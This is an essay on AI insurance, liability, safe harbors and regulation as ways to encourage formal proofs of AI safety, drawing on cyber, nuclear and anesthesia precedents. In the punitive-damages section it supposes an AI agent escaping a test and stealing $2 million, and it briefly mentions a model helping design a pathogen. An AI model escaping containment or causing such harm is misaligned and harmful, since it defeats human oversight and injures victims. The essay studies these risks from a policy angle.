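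An underwriter could use a proof's assumptions in the same way, estimating how likely each one is to fail and how much the insurer would then have to pay. KelpDAO's reliance on a single verifier would have justified a higher premium, a lower limit or a refusal to insure the bridge until KelpDAO added a second verifier. The list of assumptions might therefore be more useful to the insurer than the theorem, even when the list leads to no discount.

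Nexus Mutual is working with the Security Alliance, a group of security specialists, on cover for operational failures. It plans to offer the cover to teams that hold a certificate of good security practice and continue to meet its requirements.

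## How AI and cyber insurance have performed as incentives

Insurers have helped make dangerous technologies safer several times, and supporters of AI insurance expect them to do the same for AI. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, begins with Philadelphia in the 1700s, where wooden houses stood close together and often burned down. Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurance company there in 1752, which encouraged builders to use brick. All three have worked for Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so they have an interest in the comparison. Insurers' older record is mostly good, but cyber insurance, a much closer precedent for AI, has done worse.

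### Fire, electricity and anesthesia

In 1894 property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) because electrical equipment was starting fires in buildings they covered. UL wrote standards, tested products and certified those that passed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the UL mark became an informal test of insurability, and that electrical codes later required certified products. Insurers could check for the mark without having to understand the wiring. Because factories made thousands of identical switches, a laboratory could test a few to destruction and learn about the rest.

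It is harder to say how many fires this prevented. One UL standard from 1996 covers devices that cut the power when a damaged wire starts to spark. The national electrical code began to require these devices in 1999, and government engineers estimated that they could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from about 63,000 in 1996 to 46,000 in 2019. But electrical codes apply mainly to new wiring, and other home fires became less common too. UL also no longer depends on insurers for money, so their main contribution was starting it.

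The schedule that scores towns on their fire protection dates from 1915. A newer one uses more than 1,200 data points to grade how well communities adopt and enforce building codes. Inspectors can observe most of what matters, such as the flow from a hydrant, and little of it changes from month to month. The National Institute of Building Sciences found that adopting up-to-date codes saves $11 for every $1 it costs. That is strong evidence for the codes, but it doesn't show how many communities adopted them to get cheaper insurance.

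The medical example looks the most impressive. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists set up the Closed Claims Project to look for patterns in the files of closed malpractice cases. In many of the worst cases, nobody had noticed in time that the patient wasn't getting enough oxygen. A monitor clipped to the finger could have raised the alarm. Anesthesiologists who adopted the recommended practices paid 15–25% less for insurance. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%.

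Insurers were not solely responsible for the fall in anesthesia deaths. The finger monitors became widely available in the 1980s, when drugs and training were also improving, and the profession adopted its own monitoring standards in 1986. The size of the fall is also disputed. Studies define an anesthesia death differently, and in a 2002 review the anesthesiologist Robert Lagasse put the rate at about 1 in 13,000.

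Still, the project started from a large collection of injuries, which AI insurers lack, and worked back to safeguards that would have prevented many of them. An insurer could then check whether an operating room had the equipment. A proof shows that a safeguard works as specified, but there is usually no record of how many claims the safeguard would prevent.

Clear liability helped too. Trout (2026) notes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that American workplace injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Laws had by then made employers responsible for injuries, and their insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. The inspections were worth paying for because the insurer owed money whenever a worker got hurt, and a broad safe harbor would weaken that motive.

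### How cyber insurers priced security

Cyber insurance developed after a 2002 California law required companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Many of those people sued, and companies wanted coverage for the lawsuits. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market. It hoped insurers would work out which defenses were best and charge less to companies that used them.

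Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that cyber insurance gave companies little incentive to improve their security. Most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so better security earned little or no discount. Insurers also relied on questionnaires instead of testing systems. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, even if some old accounts still accepted a password alone.

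Competition was part of the reason. In a second article, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain that brokers and customers disliked intrusive checks, so an insurer that insisted on them risked losing business to one that only required a form. Insurers also had poor evidence about which defenses worked. Their claims files often didn't record which defenses a victim had in place, because the lawyers who ran the investigations sometimes left that out to keep plaintiffs from using it. When ransomware claims surged in 2019 and 2020, the industry was unprepared, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

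Pricing was probably somewhat more refined than this suggests. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) draws on interviews with underwriters and the pricing formulas that insurers file with US regulators, and finds that many formulas cut the premium when a customer reports having security controls. But insurers often accept these reports without checking them. The paper models an insurer that can check them after a claim.

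Suppose a company saves $5,000 a year by falsely reporting that it has a control, and has a 2% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If the insurer audits a fraction *a* of claims and refuses to pay when it finds a false answer, lying costs the company an average of 0.02 × *a* × $1 million, or $20,000 × *a*, a year. Lying therefore loses money on average once the insurer audits more than a quarter of claims.

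Travelers similarly asked a court in 2022 to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack. The company had said it used multi-factor authentication, but Travelers found that the authentication protected only the firewall. The company agreed to give up the policy. Audits after an attack can make customers answer insurers' questions more carefully, but this one came too late to prevent the attack.

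Some data suggest that the controls themselves matter. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared its customers' questionnaire answers with their cyber claims. Companies that hardened their systems, for example by switching off features they didn't need, were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. Companies that used multi-factor authentication, the control insurers had pushed hardest, were only about 1.4 times less likely to have one, and only if they used it everywhere. These are correlations, and companies that harden their systems are probably more careful in other ways. But the gap suggests that insurers had emphasized one of the less useful controls.

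Supporters of AI insurance view cyber insurance's record more favorably. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, credits cyber insurers' requirements with improving security across the whole industry, but offers no data. Trout makes a better argument that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud companies, and broadly agree on a few minimum controls. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that requiring minimum controls earlier could have made the ransomware surge less severe.

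The report also cites a finding that, among businesses with cyber insurance, the policy covers only 28% of the losses in an average breach. If a control prevents $1 million of expected losses at such a business, the insurer saves about $280,000. A fair discount can reward only that saving, however good the checking.

### Would proofs have fixed cyber insurance?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, accepts most of this criticism but is more hopeful about AI insurance. Its paper *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that cyber underwriters could price risk but not reduce it because they never had tools to see inside their customers' systems, and that AI insurance could turn out better with good verification. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the idea of independent verification organizations,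 sponsored the paper.

A machine-checked proof is an unusually good verification tool, but Schwarcz and Wolff describe several problems that better tools would not solve.

| Problem in cyber insurance | Would a proof help? |
|---|---|
| Insurers can't tell whether a control works as reported | Yes, for the proved property, if the assumptions hold |
| Customers resist intrusive checks | Partly, because rerunning a proof checker is easy but inspecting the deployment isn't |
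| Attackers change their methods | Partly, because a proof covers every input but attackers can go around the verified part |
| Nobody knows which controls prevent the most claims | No |
| Companies hide incidents | No |

If a company had tried to prove that every login to its network required a second factor, the proof would have failed at the old accounts that accepted only a password. An insurer could also check every claim, since comparing the deployed software with the verified file would cost almost nothing. In the example of the false $5,000 discount, lying would then cost the company an average of $20,000.

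Competition would still be a problem. An insurer that demanded proofs in 2015 would have lost its customers, because a proof cost far more than any discount. This is less of a problem now that AI has made proofs much cheaper. But an insurer still has to pay experts to decide which specifications deserve a discount, and its rivals can copy the list once it is published.

Trout argues that even crude premiums help, because a company that deploys more AI pays more and so has a reason to deploy less. That may be true across the industry, but it doesn't give any one company a reason to buy a proof, because the proof wouldn't change its premium.

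### Coverage that nobody priced

Much of today's AI coverage is accidental. Suppose the hospital's general liability policy covers injuries to patients and never mentions AI. If the AI software in a pump causes an overdose, the policy may well pay, even though the insurer never asked about the software. The industry calls this silent coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says it made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026.

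Insurers know little about their exposure to AI risk. Nearly half of the underwriters who answered a survey at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in a separate survey reported mature controls for autonomous agents. According to the survey's summary, which CSIS quotes, most of the answers reflect "views and opinions rather than data".

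These policies do seem to pay claims. In a 2026 survey of insurance professionals by the broker Gallagher, about a fifth said customers had suffered losses or made claims because of AI. Among those reporting losses, just over half said insurance covered the losses in full, 44% in part, and 3% not at all. This fits the optimistic view in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey and Abraham, 2025) that the market will meet the need for AI coverage as it has for earlier kinds of liability.

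But coverage can be good for victims and still be useless as an incentive. In the earlier example, the hospital's proof would prevent $240,000 a year in losses that the hospital or its insurer would otherwise pay for. The policy determines whether the hospital gets those savings.

| How the policy treats AI losses | Who pays for accidents | Hospital's yearly saving from the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Covers them silently | Insurer | Almost nothing |
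| Covers them, with a premium set by revenue | Insurer | Almost nothing |
| Excludes them | Hospital | $240,000, if it could pay for an accident |
| Covers them, with a fair discount for the proof | Insurer | $240,000 |

Silent coverage is therefore worse for verification than an exclusion. An exclusion makes a discount impossible, but the hospital still has its own reason to prevent accidents. Silent coverage removes that reason without providing another incentive.

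Insurance can also fail when the customer needs it. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that policy wording that is silent on AI could lead to disputes over cyber, professional liability and other claims. CSIS cites a social media case in which a Delaware judge ruled in February 2026 that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend the company against thousands of claims that its products were addictive.

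Lloyd's dealt with the same problem in cyber insurance by ordering its members in 2019 to state in every policy whether they covered cyber losses. Both CSIS and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommend something similar for AI. Such an order would lead some insurers to exclude AI losses, but insurers can't offer a discount on a risk they haven't acknowledged covering.

### The exclusions of 2026

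The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, made generative AI exclusions available for general liability policies from January 1, 2026. Its definition of generative AI covers any system that learns from data and can create content, including text and code, which includes almost every product that uses a language model.

Some insurers want to go further, and W.R. Berkley has filed wording that excludes any claim over the "actual or alleged use" of AI. Under such a clause, a hospital could lose its coverage just because a patient's lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint, even if it had proof that the software worked perfectly.

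By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI losses, according to reporting that CSIS cites. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for exclusions during the year. Approval only permits an insurer to use an exclusion, and AIG said it had no current plans to use its own. But *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in August that 2,369 generative AI exclusions were in force and that insurers in the standard, state-regulated market offered no replacement product. The Insurance Services Office confirmed in July that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, which would affect the payments company directly.

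The exclusions have kept spreading since September. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, found in November that they were appearing in professional liability policies as well as general liability ones, and that most customers hadn't checked. John Doyle, CEO of the broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the new clauses cover, since AI now does work ranging from drafting marketing materials to screening job applicants.

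How much AI coverage insurers have already withdrawn depends on how one counts. A table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of corporate policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Many of those combinations pair a risk with a policy that wouldn't normally cover it. For example, insurance against employment claims wouldn't normally cover patent infringement, with or without AI. The table also dates from October 2025, before the standard exclusions took effect. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and finds a mixture of explicit coverage, silent coverage and active exclusion.

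Insurers' doubts about existing safeguards may also slow the return of coverage. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to underwriters, says that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). The figure helps her company sell its product, but if it is even roughly right, showing that a company's standard cyber controls work would do little to reassure an AI insurer.

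### Why insurers find AI hard to cover

The Geneva Association has also assessed generative AI against a standard test of insurability, which the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. Five of its nine criteria concern whether insurers can calculate a price. Losses should be random and occur at a frequency suitable for pooling, the largest possible loss should be bearable, the average loss should be predictable, and the customer should not be able to hide too much from the insurer. Two market criteria require adequate premiums and acceptable coverage limits, and the last two require the insurance to fit with public policy and the law.

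Generative AI failed three criteria, had serious difficulty with five and passed one. Two of the criteria it failed concern the largest possible loss and information that customers have but insurers don't. CSIS is inconsistent about the third, naming the average loss in one place and the frequency of losses in another.

The average loss from AI is hard to predict. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot invented a refund policy, while Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. These cases have little in common beyond involving AI, so insurers have good reason to price narrower risks separately.

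A proof of the payments company's daily limit can help with that by making the loss from each incident easier to predict and by letting the insurer learn something about the software without relying on the customer's word. The largest possible loss remains a problem, because one failure could still affect many customers at once.

Insurers also limit how much they will pay. Specialist AI policies offered at most $25 million to $50 million per customer in 2026. OpenAI has reportedly bought coverage of up to $300 million, a fifth of Anthropic's settlement.

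These limits reduce the discount an insurer can offer for a proof. Suppose an AI company has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million of harm and buys $50 million of coverage. A proof that removed the risk would prevent an average of $5 million of harm a year but save the insurer only $500,000 in claims. Before the insurer's own costs and margin, a fair discount could therefore be at most $500,000 a year.

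### Proofs as the price of admission

Getting insurance at all can be worth much more to a company than getting it cheaply. CSIS points out that business customers routinely refuse to deal with suppliers that can't show they are insured.

In the earlier example, the payments company's proof reduced its premium from $200,000 to $168,000, saving it $32,000 a year. If insurers excluded payment agents that lack a proof, the company would need one to keep customers who insist on insurance. If those customers brought in $500,000 a year and the policy cost $168,000, the proof would leave the company $332,000 a year better off, about ten times the value of the discount.

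The UL mark is a precedent, as it mattered more as a condition of getting insured than as a way to lower premiums. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects companies to want to buy back the coverage that exclusions remove. CSIS suggests that California's insurance commissioner could encourage insurers to restore coverage for AI systems that pass an independent check against a recognized standard. CSIS doesn't discuss formal proofs, but an insurer could apply the same idea to them. No insurer appears to have done so publicly yet.

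The policy might say that its AI exclusion doesn't apply to unauthorized payments by an agent with a verified daily limit. The restored coverage should include payments on fake invoices below the limit, because covering only payments above it would be worth as little as a narrow safe harbor.

An insurer can cap its payout at $5 million in the policy without requiring a proof. But without the verified gate, one bad weekend could empty several accounts and use up the whole $5 million. The gate would make most incidents cost far less, so the insurer could offer the same limit at a price the company could afford.

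A proof might also help with the common exclusion for losses from failures of the underlying AI models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends this exclusion for now because three companies supply more than 80% of the market. Insurers often can't tell whether a model or the customer's own setup caused a loss. The gate's limit doesn't depend on the model, so an insurer could more safely cover those payments without determining the cause.

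In *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026), an insurance lawyer warns that a company's statements about its AI controls in an insurance application can become a warranty, a promise that lets the insurer refuse a claim if it turns out to be false. A list of proof assumptions could easily become a warranty too. For example, if an engineer at the payments company started a second copy of the gate, the insurer might refuse to pay for the resulting theft. A fairer clause would use the sample safe harbor's test of whether the company knew or should have known that the assumption was false.

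This reward also depends on insurers consistently excluding AI risks and requiring a proof to restore coverage. A company with silent coverage, under a policy that neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI, has no coverage to regain. If one insurer requires a proof while another covers the same agent after a short questionnaire, most companies will choose the second insurer.

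## Harms too large for courts and insurers to price

Safe harbors and insurance discounts both change what a company expects to pay after an accident. For the worst accidents AI might cause, a company could afford to pay for only a tiny fraction of the harm, whatever the courts decided. This is the strongest reason to require proofs instead of rewarding them.

Suppose an AI developer worth $10 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can't lose more than the $10 billion it has, so it expects to pay only $10 million a year. If a proof costing $50 million a year would halve the risk, society would gain a net $450 million a year, but the developer would reduce its expected liability by only $5 million a year, so it would turn the proof down.

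Neither reward would change that decision. Complete immunity from lawsuits is worth at most $10 million a year to this developer. The developer also has little reason to buy much insurance, so a discount on premiums would save it little.

### How bankruptcy limits liability

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzes how companies behave when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Under strict liability, a company with very few assets takes no care at all, and companies with more to lose take more care. Companies that couldn't pay in full also avoid insurance. If someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium pays for losses that bankruptcy would have spared them.

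The problem is milder under negligence, because a company that takes due care owes nothing. Suppose a cheaper proof costs the developer $8 million and halves the risk. Under strict liability, the proof would save the developer only $5 million, so the developer wouldn't buy it. If courts treated the proof as due care, the developer would save the full $10 million and would buy it. Shavell doesn't discuss safe harbors, but one tied to a proof would have the same effect, even on a judgment-proof company. The company still wouldn't buy a proof that costs more than $10 million, though halving this risk is worth $500 million a year to society.

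Trout used to think the judgment-proof problem was the main distortion in the AI industry but has changed his mind. In 2025 he calculated that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a $20 billion bill, though many start-ups could not. He also doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He thinks the race for market share and the optimism of founders matter more.

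He is probably right about $20 billion accidents, but a $1 trillion bill exceeds the net assets of every company on his list. And if executives would barely react to the prospect of losing $80 billion, they might not react much to protection from that loss either.

### Four tests for choosing rules over lawsuits

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares liability and regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether it can escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. He was writing about safety rules in general, but the same comparison applies to a proof mandate.

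Liability works better than a mandate when companies know more about the risk than the government does. The company that runs the payments agent knows more than any regulator about whether $10,000 a day is a sensible limit for its customers. Under a mandate, officials would have to set that limit and approve a formal specification. For weapons and cyberattacks, the government may know more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that governments could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of AI models, because no private evaluator could produce those scores.

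Companies' limited ability to pay for the harm they cause is a clear reason to prefer a mandate, because a ban on AI systems without formal verification constrains a company with $10 million as much as one with $1 trillion.

A developer also has less incentive to prevent harm if it might escape a lawsuit. After a large cyberattack, nobody may be able to tell which AI model the attackers used. If victims could identify the developer only a quarter of the time, its expected liability would fall from $10 million to $2.5 million. Shavell explains that courts can correct for this by multiplying damages, in this case by four. But quadrupling the damages makes no difference if the developer already can't pay the original amount. An inspector who checks a proof before deployment doesn't need to trace an attack to a particular model.

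Liability usually has lower administrative costs than a proof requirement, because it costs money mainly when something goes wrong. If 10,000 hospitals and other deployers each had to spend $500,000 a year on proofs, the total would be $5 billion a year, much of it for systems that would never have hurt anyone. This advantage matters less for catastrophes, because only a few developers build the most capable models, so few would have to pay for proofs.

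Liability does fairly well on these tests for infusion pumps and payment agents. For catastrophes, the case for setting rules in advance is strong, and the main difficulty is knowing what to require. Shavell likewise concluded that the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. But licensing, testing and inspections would also constrain them, so his comparison supports regulation but gives no particular reason to require proofs.

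The existence of harms too large for courts and insurers to price doesn't justify immunity for companies that comply with regulation. A company that only has to follow rules doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it may still do too much of a dangerous activity. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on one. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives liability a larger role. Weil objects to treating it as a stopgap until regulators act, because it directly addresses the problem that AI developers create risks for other people.

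### When one flaw reaches every customer

Even when each loss is small enough to insure, the total may not be. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million loss from its AI system. Expected claims are $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, about ten companies have a loss in a typical year. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and the only danger is a flaw in it, either none has a loss or all of them do, and the claims total $10 billion.

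| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims a year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Most years | $70–130 million | Nothing |
| Chance that claims exceed $200 million | Less than 1 in 600 | 1 in 100 |
| Money needed to pay in a very bad year | About $200 million | $10 billion |
| Yearly premium for each company | About $105,000 | About $600,000 |

The premiums include an assumed 5% annual return to investors for putting their money at risk. If failures are independent, the insurer needs about $100 million from investors on top of its premiums, which adds $5,000 to each customer's bill. If the systems share a flaw, it needs roughly $10 billion, which adds $500,000. A reinsurer can reduce this cost by combining AI risks with unrelated ones such as hurricanes, but adding more customers who use the same model doesn't help.

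Correlation also changes which proofs earn a large discount. Suppose a proof cuts the chance of the shared flaw from 1% to 0.2%. Expected claims fall by 80%, but the insurer still needs $10 billion in case the flaw appears, so the premium falls only from $600,000 to $520,000, or 13%. If each company instead has a verified gate that limits its loss to $1 million, the insurer needs only $1 billion even if the model fails everywhere at once, and the premium falls to about $60,000, a 90% discount.

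A false assumption shared by all the gates would bring back the $10 billion loss.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Courts could address this judgment-proof problem by charging companies for catastrophes that nearly happened, adding punitive damages in cases of smaller harm that reveal the same danger. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that the aim is for developers and deployers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

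For example, an AI agent might escape from a test and steal $2 million before engineers shut it down. A court would award the victims $2 million, plus punitive damages for the risk of something far worse. Suppose the $10 billion developer has a near miss of this kind about once every five years. An award of $5 billion each time would bring its expected payments to $1 billion a year, which equals the full expected harm. The developer would then buy the $50 million proof if the proof also halved the number of near misses.

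This doesn't work if near misses are rare. With one every 50 years, each award would have to be $50 billion, which the developer couldn't pay. A company of this size could pay the awards only if near misses happened at least once every ten years. Weil acknowledges in a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots.

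Companies might also prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. A verified spending limit would have stopped the $2 million theft, but it would not stop a model from helping someone design a pathogen. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and wants the size of the award to depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. That is the right quantity to consider, but a jury would have trouble estimating it.

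Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that such punitive awards might violate the constitutional right to due process, and that companies might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. The constitutional problem is serious because the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards significantly above nine times the compensatory damages would be acceptable. An award of $5 billion for a $2 million theft would be 2,500 times the compensatory damages.

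If courts allowed them, near-miss damages could restore much of the incentive to verify, but they would not compensate the victims of an actual catastrophe. A legislature that copied the SAFETY Act or the Connecticut or Texas cybersecurity laws for AI would also block near-miss damages, because those laws' safe harbors bar punitive damages.

### Compulsory insurance

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is among those who want to require AI developers to carry liability insurance. Weil favors requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk he gave in February.

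The insurer has the assets that the company lacks, so a fair premium can fully restore the company's incentive to take care, but only if the insurer can see how careful the company is. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $200 million in assets that has to buy $1 billion of coverage for a nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may train them less than it would without insurance, when its own $200 million would be at stake. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, reaches the same conclusion.

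Compulsory insurance would probably encourage proofs more than safety in general, because insurers can check proofs cheaply. A developer could lower its premium by verifying its software, but might get no discount for careful work that an insurer couldn't see.

The limit on coverage is a bigger problem. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage from commercial insurers. For a developer worth $1 billion with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $20 billion of harm, that would cover all of the harm and raise the developer's expected cost from $1 million a year to the full $20 million. But for the trillion-dollar risk, a $20 billion policy and the developer's own $10 billion would cover only 3% of the harm. Halving the risk would save the developer and its insurer $15 million together, so the $50 million proof would still not be worth buying.

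Insurers may not offer anything close to $20 billion of coverage for AI. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe coverage to be very expensive, at around 6–10% of the limit each year. He expects the market to fail well above $500 million. Catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens, could supply more coverage, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that they provide only about 0.5% of cyber coverage.

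Trout warns against a law that would require a wide range of developers and deployers to carry about $100 million of insurance each but allow exclusions. Insurers would exclude catastrophes, and the largest companies would insure themselves through captive subsidiaries, which would do little to restrain their parent companies. He would instead require a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion for named catastrophes and bar them from using their own captives. Even $2 billion would cover only 0.2% of a $1 trillion loss, but he hopes that an insurer with that much at stake would study the risks closely and refuse to cover developers that ignored its advice. The insurer could also require a formal proof as a condition of coverage, though Trout doesn't suggest this.

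A single dominant insurer could also hinder verification. If it funded a cheap way to verify AI agents, courts deciding negligence cases might start to expect everyone to use it, and the insurer would owe more whenever a customer hadn't. Trout makes this point about safety research in general and prefers strict liability, which avoids the problem.

### A mutual insurer for AI developers

The leading developers could also insure one another through a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. This would help fund proofs that are useful to the whole industry. Suppose five developers, each with a $20 billion policy, could use the same verified software to contain their models. The software costs $50 million and halves each developer's risk, which saves each developer and its insurer a combined $15 million. No developer would pay for it alone, but a mutual that covered all five would save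 $75 million.

The nuclear industry's experience is encouraging. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how operators insured by the mutual Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

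AI developers may find it harder to police one another than American utilities did. The utilities founded the institute after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and most of them had local monopolies. AI developers compete for the same customers and would have to let rivals' engineers inspect their most valuable secrets. A strict mutual would also slow its members down. To address this, Trout proposes that the government threaten to set up a compulsory pool of commercial insurers, which would charge the developers more.

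A mutual could restore an incentive to verify, and it would pay victims up to the size of its fund. But it would have the same problem of correlated loss, because its few members would be building similar models, and they could not afford a fund large enough to cover $1 trillion.

### Public backstops

Only a government can absorb losses on that scale, but it can do so without giving companies any reason to prevent them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the usual model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes three layers of compensation for a nuclear accident: about $500 million from private insurers, about $13 billion from the industry as a whole, and the rest from the government. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) instead describes the law as a cap on what the industry owes. This is closer to the statute, because Congress has promised to take whatever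 action it finds necessary to compensate the public above the industry's share, but hasn't committed to any amount.

Because every operator contributes after an accident, each has some reason to care about safety at other plants. The government's fees for covering plants did much less to encourage safety. Trout explains that these fees depended on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator couldn't lower them by running its plant more carefully.

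The backstop for terrorism insurance gives even less incentive. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers began excluding terrorism, and some major construction projects stopped because lenders required coverage. Congress agreed in 2002 to share the cost of future attacks. Insurers returned to the market, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the program a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it weakened the incentive to take precautions. A similar program for AI would help victims and keep insurance available, but it would give companies no new reason to verify their systems.

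Trout thinks national compensation funds create the worst incentives, because a company pays the same fixed tax into the fund whether it is careful or reckless. He would accept such funds only alongside strict regulation.

A government could do better by charging each company for the risk it creates. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that developers pay a fee for each large training run, based on a survey of experts about the chance of disaster. Experts would earn more for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted, which in theory rewards honesty. The government could leave out a developer's own estimates when calculating that developer's fee.

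If the experts accepted the figures for the $10 billion developer, its fee would be $1 billion a year. A proof that convinced them the risk had halved would save it $500 million. This would restore the full incentive to verify without waiting for a near miss, even for a disaster that left nobody to sue. However, the fee depends entirely on the experts' estimates, and there is no record of past disasters to check them against. If the experts put the chance at 1 in 10,000, the fee would be $100 million. At 1 in 100, it would be $10 billion, which is everything the developer has.

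### A certificate that moves the risk to the public

Kierans and colleagues propose that a federal body certify AI developers' safety practices, and that certified developers receive a cap on liability. They note that a cap doesn't limit the harm itself. Their proposal concerns documentation and governance, but a legislature could offer the same cap to developers who supply a formal proof.

A much larger developer, worth $500 billion, might have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $400 billion of harm. Because it could pay for that harm in full, its expected liability is $400 million a year, which gives it a strong incentive to be careful. If a proof costing $50 million a year prevented 5% of the risk and qualified the developer for a $10 billion liability cap, its expected liability would fall to $9.5 million a year. The developer would gain about $340 million a year by buying the proof,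 even though the proof would cost $30 million a year more than the expected harm it prevented.

Victims and taxpayers would then bear about $370 million of expected harm a year. The developer would also have much less financial reason to take further precautions, since halving the remaining risk would save it less than $5 million a year with the cap, compared with $190 million without it. The cap would change nothing for the $10 billion developer, but it does the most damage here because this company could have paid.

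Schwartzstein and Shleifer make a respectable case for such protection. They show that when an innovation is worth more to society than to the company behind it, reducing the risk of lawsuits can make everyone better off. They argue that in some situations, meeting a safety standard should protect a company from liability completely. But the standard has to reflect how risky the company is, and a proof of one property may provide little information about that.

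Trout defends a different kind of cap. He would set it well above what the developer could pay and require insurance, so that more money would be at stake than under ordinary liability. He doubts that raising a cap much beyond $200 billion would lead to more care. A $10 billion cap for a $500 billion company would instead put less money at stake than ordinary liability does.

### If nobody can write the specification

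A mandate avoids the judgment-proof problem, but someone still has to specify what companies must prove. Suppose the law prohibited any general-purpose model without a proof that it can't help anyone make a biological weapon. Nobody can yet write that specification, so a strict regulator would have to ban all general-purpose models. A lenient regulator might accept a proof that the software filtering users' questions never crashes, and developers could then advertise a government-approved proof that has almost nothing to do with weapons.

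Rewards avoid that choice because they can expand as researchers learn to prove more, and products without a useful proof can stay on the market in the meantime.

Advocates of a mandate can answer that if a system might cause $1 trillion of harm and nobody can show that it won't, they would rather keep it off the market. Rewards that grow with what people can prove will grow slowest for the most dangerous systems, because those are the hardest to specify.

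Whether banning an AI model is worthwhile depends on the odds of disaster. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, a ban prevents $1 billion a year in expected harm, so the ban is a mistake if the model's benefits to society exceed $1 billion a year. If the chance is 1 in 10, the benefits would have to exceed $100 billion a year for the ban to be a mistake. Experts disagree widely about these odds, and it isn't clear that a dollar figure makes sense for human extinction.

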